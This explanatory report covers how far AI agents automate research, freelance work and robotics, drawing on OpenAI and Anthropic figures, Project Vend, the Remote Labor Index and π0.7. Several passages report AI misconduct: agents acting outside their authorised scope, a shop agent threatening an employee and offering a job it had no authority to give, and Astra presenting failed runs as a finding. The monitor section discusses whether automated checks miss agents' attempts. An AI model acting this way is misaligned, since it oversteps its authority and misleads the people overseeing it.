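On 6 September 2026, three days after it released Astra, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks while a person directs it, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to work on, decide which ideas and results deserve more effort, and have the final say on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the human researcher's role is roughly that of collaborator or consultant, well short of observer.

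Much of OpenAI's evidence is about how heavily its researchers use agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on them, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. The agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work, whereas before June they had run for less time than the humans worked. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, although OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025.

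These figures show that researchers find agents worth using. They are a weaker measure of how much research gets done, since three agents working all day on a bad idea also count as three days of work. OpenAI acknowledges that its overall progress probably isn't growing as fast as these figures.

OpenAI had an AI system judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and excluded cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

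This means that agents completed fewer than half of such tasks unaided, however often they succeeded. If they succeeded at 80 out of 100, for example, they did fewer than 40 without any intervention. But some of OpenAI's agents might have succeeded if their users had left them alone, since people don't intervene only when an agent would otherwise fail. When Anthropic looked at why people interrupt Claude Code, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements.

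The tasks in this statistic are also shorter than the longest ones in OpenAI's definition of an intern, which take a few days. OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so the longer tasks would probably require even more help.

"Intern" seems a fair name for this, because an intern also gets a defined problem and has a supervisor. High-level planning still makes up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents write, but the agents have taken over some smaller jobs. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting experiments saw attendance fall, and one has stopped holding sessions so that it can work on other improvements. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, a more capable system that would still work under human supervision, by March 2028.

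### Anthropic's index, on which Claude "leads" 26% of the work

Anthropic published its own measure eleven days later. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by Anthropic's count, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The scale comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI, which lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates how far AI had automated each one.

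| Level | Name | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | Occasionally helps, for example with looking something up, without changing how people do the work |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and puts the parts together |
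| 4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

On this scale, "leads" means that Claude does most of a task that a person requested and will have to approve. Claude led a quarter of Anthropic's research in this sense, without deciding its direction. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so at least 64% was at level 3, where people still direct the work closely.

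Anthropic said that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work the company measured. According to Mint, a level 5 system would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without a person.

A task counts towards the total only once it moves from level 3 to level 4, so the rise from under 1% in February to 26% in August does not mean that Claude contributed 26 times as much. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a moderate improvement could have moved them all up within a few months. The index could also stay flat while Claude improved, if the improvements happened within levels. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* gives a figure of 1% for March, so nearly all of the rise came after that.

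The ratings are also uncertain. Anthropic used its own models to produce them from Slack messages and other internal records. Epoch AI calls even its own ratings "quite subjective". The line between levels 3 and 4 depends on how closely someone directed the work, and written records may miss much of this direction, such as a spoken decision about what the agent should try next.

A staff survey has problems too. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the size of a survey on how staff used the models, as well as the framing and coarseness of its questions, and added that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys. The index at least doesn't rely on staff estimating their own speed. Outsiders may be able to check the index in future,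 because Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to its employees' (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The lack of any work at level 5 is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. If agents did nine tenths of every project and people did the last tenth, the index would still show nothing at level 5, even though research might be moving much faster.

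### What happened when outsiders tested whole research questions

Both companies were describing their own systems. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) independently tested whether agents could get from a research question to a result. In their two case studies, agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

This fits OpenAI's description of an intern, who does well-defined tasks while people judge which results are worth pursuing. Writing code and running experiments may have become easier for agents than working out whether the experiments answer the question. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, though, and authors may be hard to please when someone else works on their question. A useful comparison would be how often they would reject the work of a capable doctoral student given the same question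 and the same amount of time.

The test is still a useful complement to the companies' figures. These two projects would score very high on a measure of how much of the work an agent does, since the agents did all of the engineering, but zero on a measure of whether the research was acceptable. A researcher who receives such a result saves weeks of programming but still has to find out what is wrong with it.

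### Thirty thousand agents and the software that watches them

About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Staff could not approve every action, so Anthropic uses software to check them. Mint reports that a monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out. That month it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A separate system reads records of the agents' work afterwards. It flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person.

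On paper this resembles level 4 of Feng and colleagues' scale, with software as the approver, but for the staff it is close to level 5. Its safety depends on how well the monitor works, which can't be judged from the share of blocked actions. A low share could mean that the agents rarely attempt actions they shouldn't, or that the monitor misses most of those attempts.

In 2026, agents under test acted outside the scope their developers had authorised, and OpenAI paused some of its training as a result. This kind of misconduct requires considerable autonomy, because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle doesn't get far outside its instructions. An agent's ability to work towards a goal for hours is therefore no evidence that it will behave dependably, and if it behaves badly, its persistence lets it do more damage before anyone notices.

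### Project Vend: a month as a shopkeeper

Running an office shop is much simpler than doing research, and it has a clear measure of success. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They called the experiment Project Vend and the shopkeeper Claudius. The Decoder reports that the first phase lasted a month. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad on which customers paid. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes part of the instructions, which told the model to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

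Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to reply to customers on Slack. It could search the web, and it kept notes because the full history of the shop was too long for it to process at once. People did all the physical work. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge and also acted as the wholesaler, without telling Claudius.

The shop lost money. Its value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes, which had become a fashion among the staff, and sold them for less than it had paid. It ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It also kept charging $3 for a Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that a fridge next to the shop had the same drink for free.

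Not all of these mistakes came from a lack of understanding. When an employee questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of Claudius's customers, Claudius agreed that the point was excellent, announced that it would abolish discount codes, and brought them back within days. An agent can evidently give the right answer to a question about its business and still not act on it days later, a weakness that a test made up only of questions would miss.

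On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to look for other restocking services. It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after wrongly concluding that the episode had been an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this or exactly how it ended.

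Anthropic said it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. But it thought better tools and instructions could fix many of the problems, and it tried them in a second phase.

### What made the shop better

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, with results up to December of that year. Claudius now ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It had a database of customers and orders, a proper web browser, a way to collect payment before ordering, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

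The business was still tiny. Anthropic had installed a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to put some pressure on Claudius. In one message, Seymour Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 for the quarter, or 17.7% of a $15,000 target. It gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, but the correct figure is $12,350.80.

Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow a procedure. Previously, when a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had named a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Now it had to research both before replying. Customers paid more and waited longer, but Claudius could keep its promises. Adding a separate agent for T-shirts, hats and similar items also helped, partly because it let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

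The chief executive helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% after its arrival, and the number of free items halved. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop all of the revenue from a sale. It rejected over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved roughly eight in nine, which comes close to the meaningless approvals that Feng and colleagues worry about. Anthropic points out that Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots. This made Cash less useful as a check on Claudius than a checker that made different mistakes would have been.

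The two agents also sometimes wrote to each other all night about "eternal transcendence". Those nights would score very highly if success were measured only by time without human involvement.

IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the new model, instructions, tools and colleagues were introduced together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The customers' behavior changed as well, since Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts.

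### Customers who try to cheat

By the end of 2025, Claudius had become fairly dependable with honest customers. Anthropic says the agent reliably found products, set prices that left a margin and completed sales. It did much worse when people tried to trick it or asked for something unusual.

An engineer asked Claudius whether it would agree in advance on a price for onions in January. Claudius and Cash were ready to do so until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. An employee once persuaded it, without evidence, that his colleagues had all voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius ended up announcing that a member of staff had been elected to the post,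 and the people running the experiment had to step in. *Wall Street Journal* reporters also got things for free when Anthropic let them test a version of the shop in their newsroom.

Anthropic suspects that many of these problems stem from training the models to be helpful, which leads them to make decisions as a friend would. This is pleasant in a chatbot but can lose a shop money. The agents still needed a lot of human help, both to stock shelves and to resolve trouble with customers. Claudius also had no direct access to payments, so a person had to approve its purchases. In Feng and colleagues' terms, people were observers of its prices but approvers of its spending. Requiring approval seems sensible given how Claudius handled the metal cubes.

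Both phases used models that Anthropic has since replaced, so the specific mistakes are a poor guide to how the newest models would behave. The improvement between the phases suggests that better tools and rules can quickly reduce some of these weaknesses.

### The simulated shop

Before Project Vend, Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, a benchmark in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine business. It is meant to test whether a model can keep working sensibly over a long period, because a model that needs help every few hours has limited economic value. According to IntuitionLabs, some models can accumulate substantial net worth over a simulated year.

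Claudius's first month was far less successful than that. The comparison is rough, because profit in a simulation depends on how its designers set the prices and the demand, and the models with the best simulated results may not be the ones that ran the real shop. Simulations are better for comparing models or measuring how much a new tool helps, because every model can face the same conditions. But they mostly contain problems that their designers thought of, and designers would have been unlikely to think of an illegal onion contract or a rigged vote for chief executive. Anthropic gives the variety of such surprises as part of its reason for opening a real shop.

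## The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects judged as a client would

Project Vend covered one kind of business, while Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on many kinds of paid work in *Remote Labor Index*. They bought finished projects from freelancers on Upwork, a large online marketplace, gave the same briefs to AI agents, and had people compare the results. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, runs the index with the data company Scale AI. Dan Hendrycks, whose definition of AGI deliberately leaves out automation, is one of the paper's senior authors.

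### How the index works

Each project consists of a brief, the files needed for the work, and the product a professional delivered. The researchers collected 550 projects and kept 240, from 23 of the 64 fields in Upwork's classification, including animation, 3D modelling, architecture, game development and data analysis. In total, the projects took people more than 6,000 hours and were worth $143,991. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but the longest took 450 hours and the most expensive cost $22,500. The freelancers reported most of these times and prices themselves.

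Evaluators read the brief, compare the agent's work with the professional's, and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. They forgive small flaws if the professional's version has similar ones. They judge each project independently, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects where they find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues had also tried detailed checklists, but a product could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of a professional standard, particularly in design.

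The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but two people who each rejected 97% of projects at random would agree about as often. The researchers checked every product that the evaluators had accepted. They also re-judged 50 random projects and found no good product that the evaluators had rejected. But a sample of 50 can't rule out an error rate of up to 5.8%, which is more than twice the best score at launch.

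The index also doesn't include a score for a second freelancer. The researchers kept only projects that the original professional had completed successfully, which sets the human standard at 100%. Another experienced freelancer working from the same written briefs would probably fail some of the projects, so an agent's automation rate can't be read as a percentage of what a typical freelancer achieves.

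### From 2.5% to 15.8%

Manus, a commercial product, was the best agent when the index launched in October 2025. These are some results from the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, with each rate converted into a number of projects.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.25% | 3 |
| Manus, best at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
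| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Scale Labs gives no confidence intervals. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, the 95% intervals would be roughly 1% to 5% for Manus and 12% to 21% for Fable 5, so the rise is far too large to be due to chance. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 is only five projects and could easily be due to chance.

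In early July, Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, reported a slightly higher score for Fable 5, 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. The current 15.8% matches 38 successes out of 240, so the evaluators have probably since judged the missing projects and accepted three of them. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out after these July figures.

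The testing conditions also became more generous. In 2025 the limit was $30 of computing per project, and the average agent spent $2.34. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the three newest models could spend $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, because its tokens cost more. They had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics chip where a project needed one. A second agent inspected each product as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work until this critic approved it or the money ran out.

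The sixfold rise since launch therefore comes partly from changes to the harness. The Center for AI Safety reports that the critic improves results but doesn't say by how much. But Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in Claude Code with the same tools and a critic, and Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects. This suggests that much of the recent improvement comes from the model.

An agent that succeeds isn't necessarily cheap. If Fable 5 had used its full $150 on every project, each accepted product would have cost about $950, because someone also has to pay for the failures. The average price of a professional's work in the index is $633. Fable 5's real costs were probably lower, since the limit was high enough for most projects to finish below it, and a client could save money by choosing suitable projects. But the index's own measure of savings ignores failed attempts altogether. Mazeika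 and colleagues call it autoflation:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(H, A) / Σ H

H is the professional's price for a project, A is the cost of the cheapest acceptable AI version, and both sums run over all projects. If no agent succeeds, A counts as infinite, so the project's cost stays at H. The formula in effect assumes that the client knows in advance which agent will succeed, if any, and spends nothing on checking.

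### A ring, a bathroom and an advert for tree surgeons

One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise (a pointed oval stone) in place of the rectangular one. The designer had to deliver a 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but a client would not have accepted it. On closer inspection, the prongs (the small claws that hold the stone) were rounded in a way that the Center for AI Safety calls low-effort.

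Another project started from a scanned floor plan of a flat, with photographs and measurements. The client wanted three bathroom designs, each with at least three views, and six ways of furnishing the flat. For the chosen layout, the client also wanted plans for lighting, sockets, floor finishes and toilet installation. The scanned plan was in metric units, but the new plans had to be in feet and inches.

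GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, but had made it with an image generator. Its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures, so a builder working from it would not have produced the room in the picture. Fable 5's plans were more accurate and its 3D models more detailed, but they were still not good enough to accept. Fable 5 also failed on a third project, a one-minute animated advert for a tree care company, for which the only material was a recorded voiceover. Newer AI models moved the figures more smoothly and matched them better to the sound.

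Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults in roughly 400 evaluations of the agents they tested in 2025. One product could have several faults.

| Fault | Share of AI products | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Child-like drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes |
| Corrupt or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
| Inconsistency | 14.8% | A house that changes between views |

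The ring would count as poor quality, and the faked bathroom as inconsistency. An agent could have caught many of the other faults by opening its own files before sending them. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents being unable to check and correct their work, especially when this means looking at a building from several angles or playing a game. A critic agent should help most with faults like these. It seems less likely to help with the ring's prongs if the underlying model can't judge them as a jeweller would.

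The agents' few successes in 2025 were mostly in sound and images, with some in writing and data retrieval. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and wrote code for interactive charts. Manus produced two acceptable Halloween adverts from a client's food photographs and a discount code. Such projects consist mostly of generating text, code, sound or an image, and have few separate files that must match.

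### Why AI judges were too generous

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it. Its judge, an AI agent, opened both products in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center adjusted a single threshold until the judge accepted roughly 3% of the products from four earlier models, about the same share as people had. It then tested the judge on two models it hadn't evaluated before.

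| | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) |

The judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's products. Only 15 of the model's products were good, so at least 28 of those accepted were bad, and a client who relied on the judge would have paid mostly for bad work.

The Center's explanation is that judging a project requires much the same skills as doing it. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry to discover that GPT-5.5 had faked its bathroom. Agents are still weakest at operating this kind of software, so the judge has the same weakness as the agents it grades. How the Center set the threshold may also have contributed. Earlier models often made glaring errors, and a threshold that fits their work may not exclude a product that only looks good.

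The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it could be used to follow relative progress. A critic agent can also be useful despite missing some faults, because the ones it finds help improve the product. A judge, however, has to find every fault that would make a client refuse the work.

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, has a milder version of this problem. Its automatic grader agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with one another.

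### Long projects were no harder than short ones

METR fits its curves on the assumption that a model succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long the professional had worked on them, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with length.

One reason is that the index mixes very different kinds of work. Current models can take minutes to finish some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe a piece of music or test a game in real time, even when a skilled person could do it quickly. Hours of human work measure difficulty reasonably well within programming, where a longer task usually involves more of the same kind of work, but not across tasks as different as designing a logo and transcribing music.

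Fable 5's 38 successes leave only a few in each group, and the freelancers reported a time for only 84% of the projects, so a modest slope in either direction could go undetected.

### Two tests with higher scores

Models have done far better on GDPval, where OpenAI supplies the context for each task and professionals compare the model's work with a person's without knowing which is which. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues described models as near human parity on the kinds of task GDPval contains, such as writing, web search and administration. At the time, no agent scored above 2.5% on their own index.

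Much of the difference comes from the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which take people more than twice as long on average as the tasks in earlier benchmarks and far more often involve video, sound or 3D models. Unlike in a blind comparison, evaluators for the index know which product is the professional's, because they use it as the reference, and this could make them stricter with the agent's. The context supplied to agents explains less of the difference, since the index also gives them a complete brief and all the necessary files.

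Epoch AI made its test harder in this respect by requiring models to gather context themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Each task has a rubric listing requirements that Epoch would also apply to an employee's work. In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected every product or sent it back for revision.

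Hong and colleagues describe how a single mistake spoiled a piece of research. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Such an experiment could meet many rubric items, such as running the right models and reporting the results clearly, and still reach a false main conclusion. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

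An agent can score high on a rubric and still have few of its products accepted, because a client needs every important requirement met in the same product. If every project has ten essential requirements and an agent meets 90% of them overall, the share of acceptable products depends on how the failures are spread across projects.

| Where the failures fall | Rubric score | Acceptable products |
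|---|---|---|
| All in one project out of ten, which misses everything | 90% | 90% |
| Independently, each requirement met with a 90% chance | 90% | 0.9¹⁰, or 35% |
| One missed requirement in every project | 90% | 0% |

Epoch's results resemble the last row, but with a lower score. If the requirements were independent, a model scoring 65% would produce an acceptable product only about 1% of the time. Real rubrics also contain minor items that a client might overlook, and Hong and colleagues suspect the models earned many points on the easier items.

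The same arithmetic suggests why acceptance can rise quickly. If a project has ten independent requirements, an automation rate of 2.5% means meeting each one about 69% of the time, and a rate of 15.8% means about 83%. A moderate improvement on each requirement would thus be enough for a sixfold rise in accepted projects. The number ten is invented and real faults aren't independent, so this calculation makes rapid growth less surprising but can't predict it.

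A rubric score is more useful to someone who plans to finish the work themselves, provided the mistakes are easy to find, while acceptance better indicates whether the client still needs to hire anyone. For example, Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. Removing it also lowers the reported average, because the test no longer includes what the models do best.

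### Work the index leaves out

The Remote Labor Index has a similar gap. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing and related fields because AI could already do many of those projects, so including them would have provided little information. That is sensible for a benchmark meant to track progress, but it makes the automation rate lower than the share of all freelance work that agents could do. The small amount of programming in the benchmark has the same effect. The researchers compared the benchmark with Upwork by classifying the names of Upwork's fields rather than the jobs clients post, and they note that the jobs are more concentrated in software.

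Other exclusions make the agents look better. The index leaves out work that requires talking to clients, such as tutoring and customer service, and work in teams, such as project management. It also leaves out open-ended roles and work whose value takes time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. Much ordinary office work is of these kinds. For example, a secretary who deals with changing requests all week doesn't produce one final file that three evaluators could compare with another.

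The lack of conversation probably makes the index easier than real freelance work in one way and harder in another. Real clients often don't know what they want, and part of a freelancer's job is to find out, but each brief in the index already contains everything the agent needs. The difficulty for agents is that the 2025 instructions barred them from asking questions, and they could submit only once. A human freelancer could have shown the jeweller's client a draft, heard that the prongs were wrong, and corrected them.

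It is hard to say which of these biases is larger, so 15.8% shouldn't be read as the share of remote work that AI can do. An agent that scored 100% could still be worse than people at everything the index excludes. For the kinds of paid work it includes, the index is the most demanding of the three tests, because it gives no credit for a nearly finished project.

### What happened to demand for freelancers

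Clients can use an agent before it matches a professional. Someone who would have paid $100 for a poster may accept a slightly worse one that costs almost nothing, even though that poster counts as a failure on the index. Demand for freelancers can therefore fall in areas where the automation rate is still low.

There are signs of this at the cheap end of the market. According to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), Upwork's managers told investors early in 2026 that AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less. The median project in the index, at $200, is within that range. Huxiu also cites a count by the data firm Vollna of more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025, in which postings fell in 11 of 12 major categories. Writing, which the index mostly excludes, fell by 32%, and translation by 20%. A decline this broad could also reflect a weak economy or clients moving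 to other platforms.

Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang at UCLA followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), they found that demand in the fields most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Freelancers' education, experience and ratings also became weaker predictors of whom clients would hire, while their posted hourly rates became a stronger one. Clients who believe that anyone with a chatbot can do decent work have reason to give price more weight.

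AI also creates freelance work. Upwork (2026) reported that the number of new contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13%. That would mean freelancers' total earnings from such work rose by about 65%.

On 10 November 2026, OpenAI and Upwork published a joint study of this market. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reports that demand is shifting between services, more types of project now call for AI, and clients are bundling tasks differently. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the main figures. AI-related fixed-price projects had budgets about 52% higher than other fixed-price projects in the same field and month. Advertised rates for AI-related hourly jobs were only 1.5% higher, but freelancers worked about 41% more hours on them in the first 90 days.

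These comparisons suggest that AI-related projects are bigger rather than better paid by the hour, but they come from different sets of contracts, so they can't be combined into one worker's income. The price and hours data end in April 2026, before the index's July results, and show associations rather than effects of AI. Both companies also have a financial interest in the outcome, since one sells AI and the other earns money when clients hire freelancers. Comparing the budgets of posted projects also misses clients who used a chatbot instead of posting one.

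## Robots in homes and factories: general models given a body

An AI agent can compete for freelance jobs on Upwork because freelancers there deliver files, but folding shirts, packing parcels and clearing a kitchen table also require a body. Robotics companies now build machines for such work using the same kind of model that runs a chatbot. These robots are much more general than earlier ones, but they succeed less often at new tasks than at those they trained on, and people still step in to help them in paid work.

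### How an instruction becomes a movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images, a written instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, and produces a series of movements. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* traces the idea to RT-2, which Google built in 2023. Google took a language model that could also process images and trained it to output robot actions directly. In one test, researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter with framed photos of Snoop Dogg, Tom Cruise and Taylor Swift, and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did, although she appeared nowhere in the robot data from which the model had learned how to move a can, because the model had learned what she looks like from the internet.

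The newest model that the start-up Physical Intelligence has announced by name is π0.7, from April 2026. It has about 5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Roughly 4 billion of them form its backbone, which Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, took from Gemma 3, a Google model for text and images. A smaller network, the action expert, turns what the backbone has worked out into movement. When someone tells the robot to clean the kitchen, the system goes through five steps:

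1. A planning model of the same design picks the next small step, such as "open the fridge door".
2. An image generator can draw what the cameras should see once that step has gone well.
3. The backbone processes the instruction, the drawing, the joint positions and the views from up to four cameras, including frames from the last few seconds.
4. The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into 50 successive commands for the joints.
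5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands while the model works on the next batch.

On most of the company's robots, 50 commands cover one second of movement.

The backbone supplies vocabulary, object recognition and general knowledge. A robot needs this knowledge to pick out a spoon when someone asks for the object they would use to eat soup, and π0.7 followed unusual requests like this much better than its predecessors did. To protect this knowledge, Ai and colleagues stop the action expert's errors from altering the backbone during training. But text and pictures contain little about how hard to grip a wet cucumber or how a sleeve falls when released, so the model has to learn that from recordings of movement.

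### Learning from bad examples

Most VLAs learn mainly from good demonstrations recorded through teleoperation, in which people operate the robots by remote control. Ai and colleagues also used clumsy demonstrations, failed attempts, recordings of robots run by earlier models, first-person videos, and material from the web. A model that simply imitated all this would also imitate the mistakes, so people rated the recordings from 1 to 5 for quality and marked where something went wrong. Each recording also carried a label for its speed. When the robot is in use, its operators ask for quality 5, a fast pace and no mistakes.

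Ai and colleagues tested the labels by training eight versions of the model on different amounts of laundry data. Without labels, adding poorer demonstrations could make the robot worse at folding. With labels, it kept improving as the data grew, even though the data's average quality fell. This matters because good demonstrations are expensive, while robots produce failed attempts all the time.

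### Unfamiliar kitchens, an unfamiliar robot and an air fryer

π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks it has trained on, which include making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. On new tasks, or familiar tasks with a robot that has never done them, it succeeds 60% to 80% of the time.

Ai and colleagues tested the model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot received three to six instructions in a row, such as to tidy things away or wipe up a spill. The model did far better than the company's two previous models. But the score is the share of individual instructions that the robot followed, which is a more lenient measure than the share of scenarios it completed. A robot that followed each instruction 90% of the time, with independent errors, would complete a six-instruction scenario only 53% of the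 time.

In the most impressive result, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of large, heavy industrial arms, although Ai and colleagues had collected shirt-folding data only with much smaller and lighter ones. It succeeded 80% of the time. Human operators of the light arms usually tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table. The model wasn't just replaying their recorded movements, because it grasped the cloth from straight above, which suits the heavy arms better.

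Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with the heavy arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control. π0.7 therefore did about as well as experts using an awkward machine for the first time, but this doesn't show that it folds shirts as well as a person does by hand. Each operator had only three attempts and no practice, and with about 30 attempts in total, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 91%.

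π0.7 did less well with an air fryer. When the researchers told it only to load a sweet potato, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the task, according to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026). It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. After the researchers trained the planning model on those spoken instructions, the robot could do the task on its own about as well as it had with coaching.

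Even this was not entirely new to the model. After a long search, the company found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some related material in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues admit that in a collection this large they often can't tell which tasks are truly new. They argue that generalisation consists of recombining familiar pieces. Whether a task is truly new hardly matters to a user as long as the robot does the job, but it does matter for predicting what the robot will do with an appliance unlike any in the data.

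π0.7 would probably do about as well on the coffee test in a stranger's home as it did with the air fryer. It can make a double espresso, and it can follow instructions in a kitchen it has never seen. To pass, it would have to do both at once, with an unfamiliar coffee machine and without coaching.

### Google's robots, and the light bulb

Google DeepMind released its own models in July 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, presents them as a step from moving a robot's arms to controlling its whole body, "from feet to fingertips". The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes* explains that a VLA controls the motors, while a separate model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans the task and decides what to do next. Physical Intelligence divides the work in much the same way.

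Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* lists the success rates Google published for individual tasks. Apollo is a humanoid robot made by Apptronik.

| Task | Robot | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrew a light bulb | Apollo, Sharpa hands | 92% |
| Screw in a light bulb | Apollo, Sharpa hands | 36% |
| Close a rubbish bag | Apollo, Sharpa hands | 44% |
| Close a zip-lock bag | Apollo, Sharpa hands | 40% |
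| Pick objects from a shelf | Apollo, Inspire hands | 76.3% |
| Pick objects from the floor | Apollo, Inspire hands | 45.7% |
| Pick up and place objects generally | Franka Duo arms with gripper | 74.2% |
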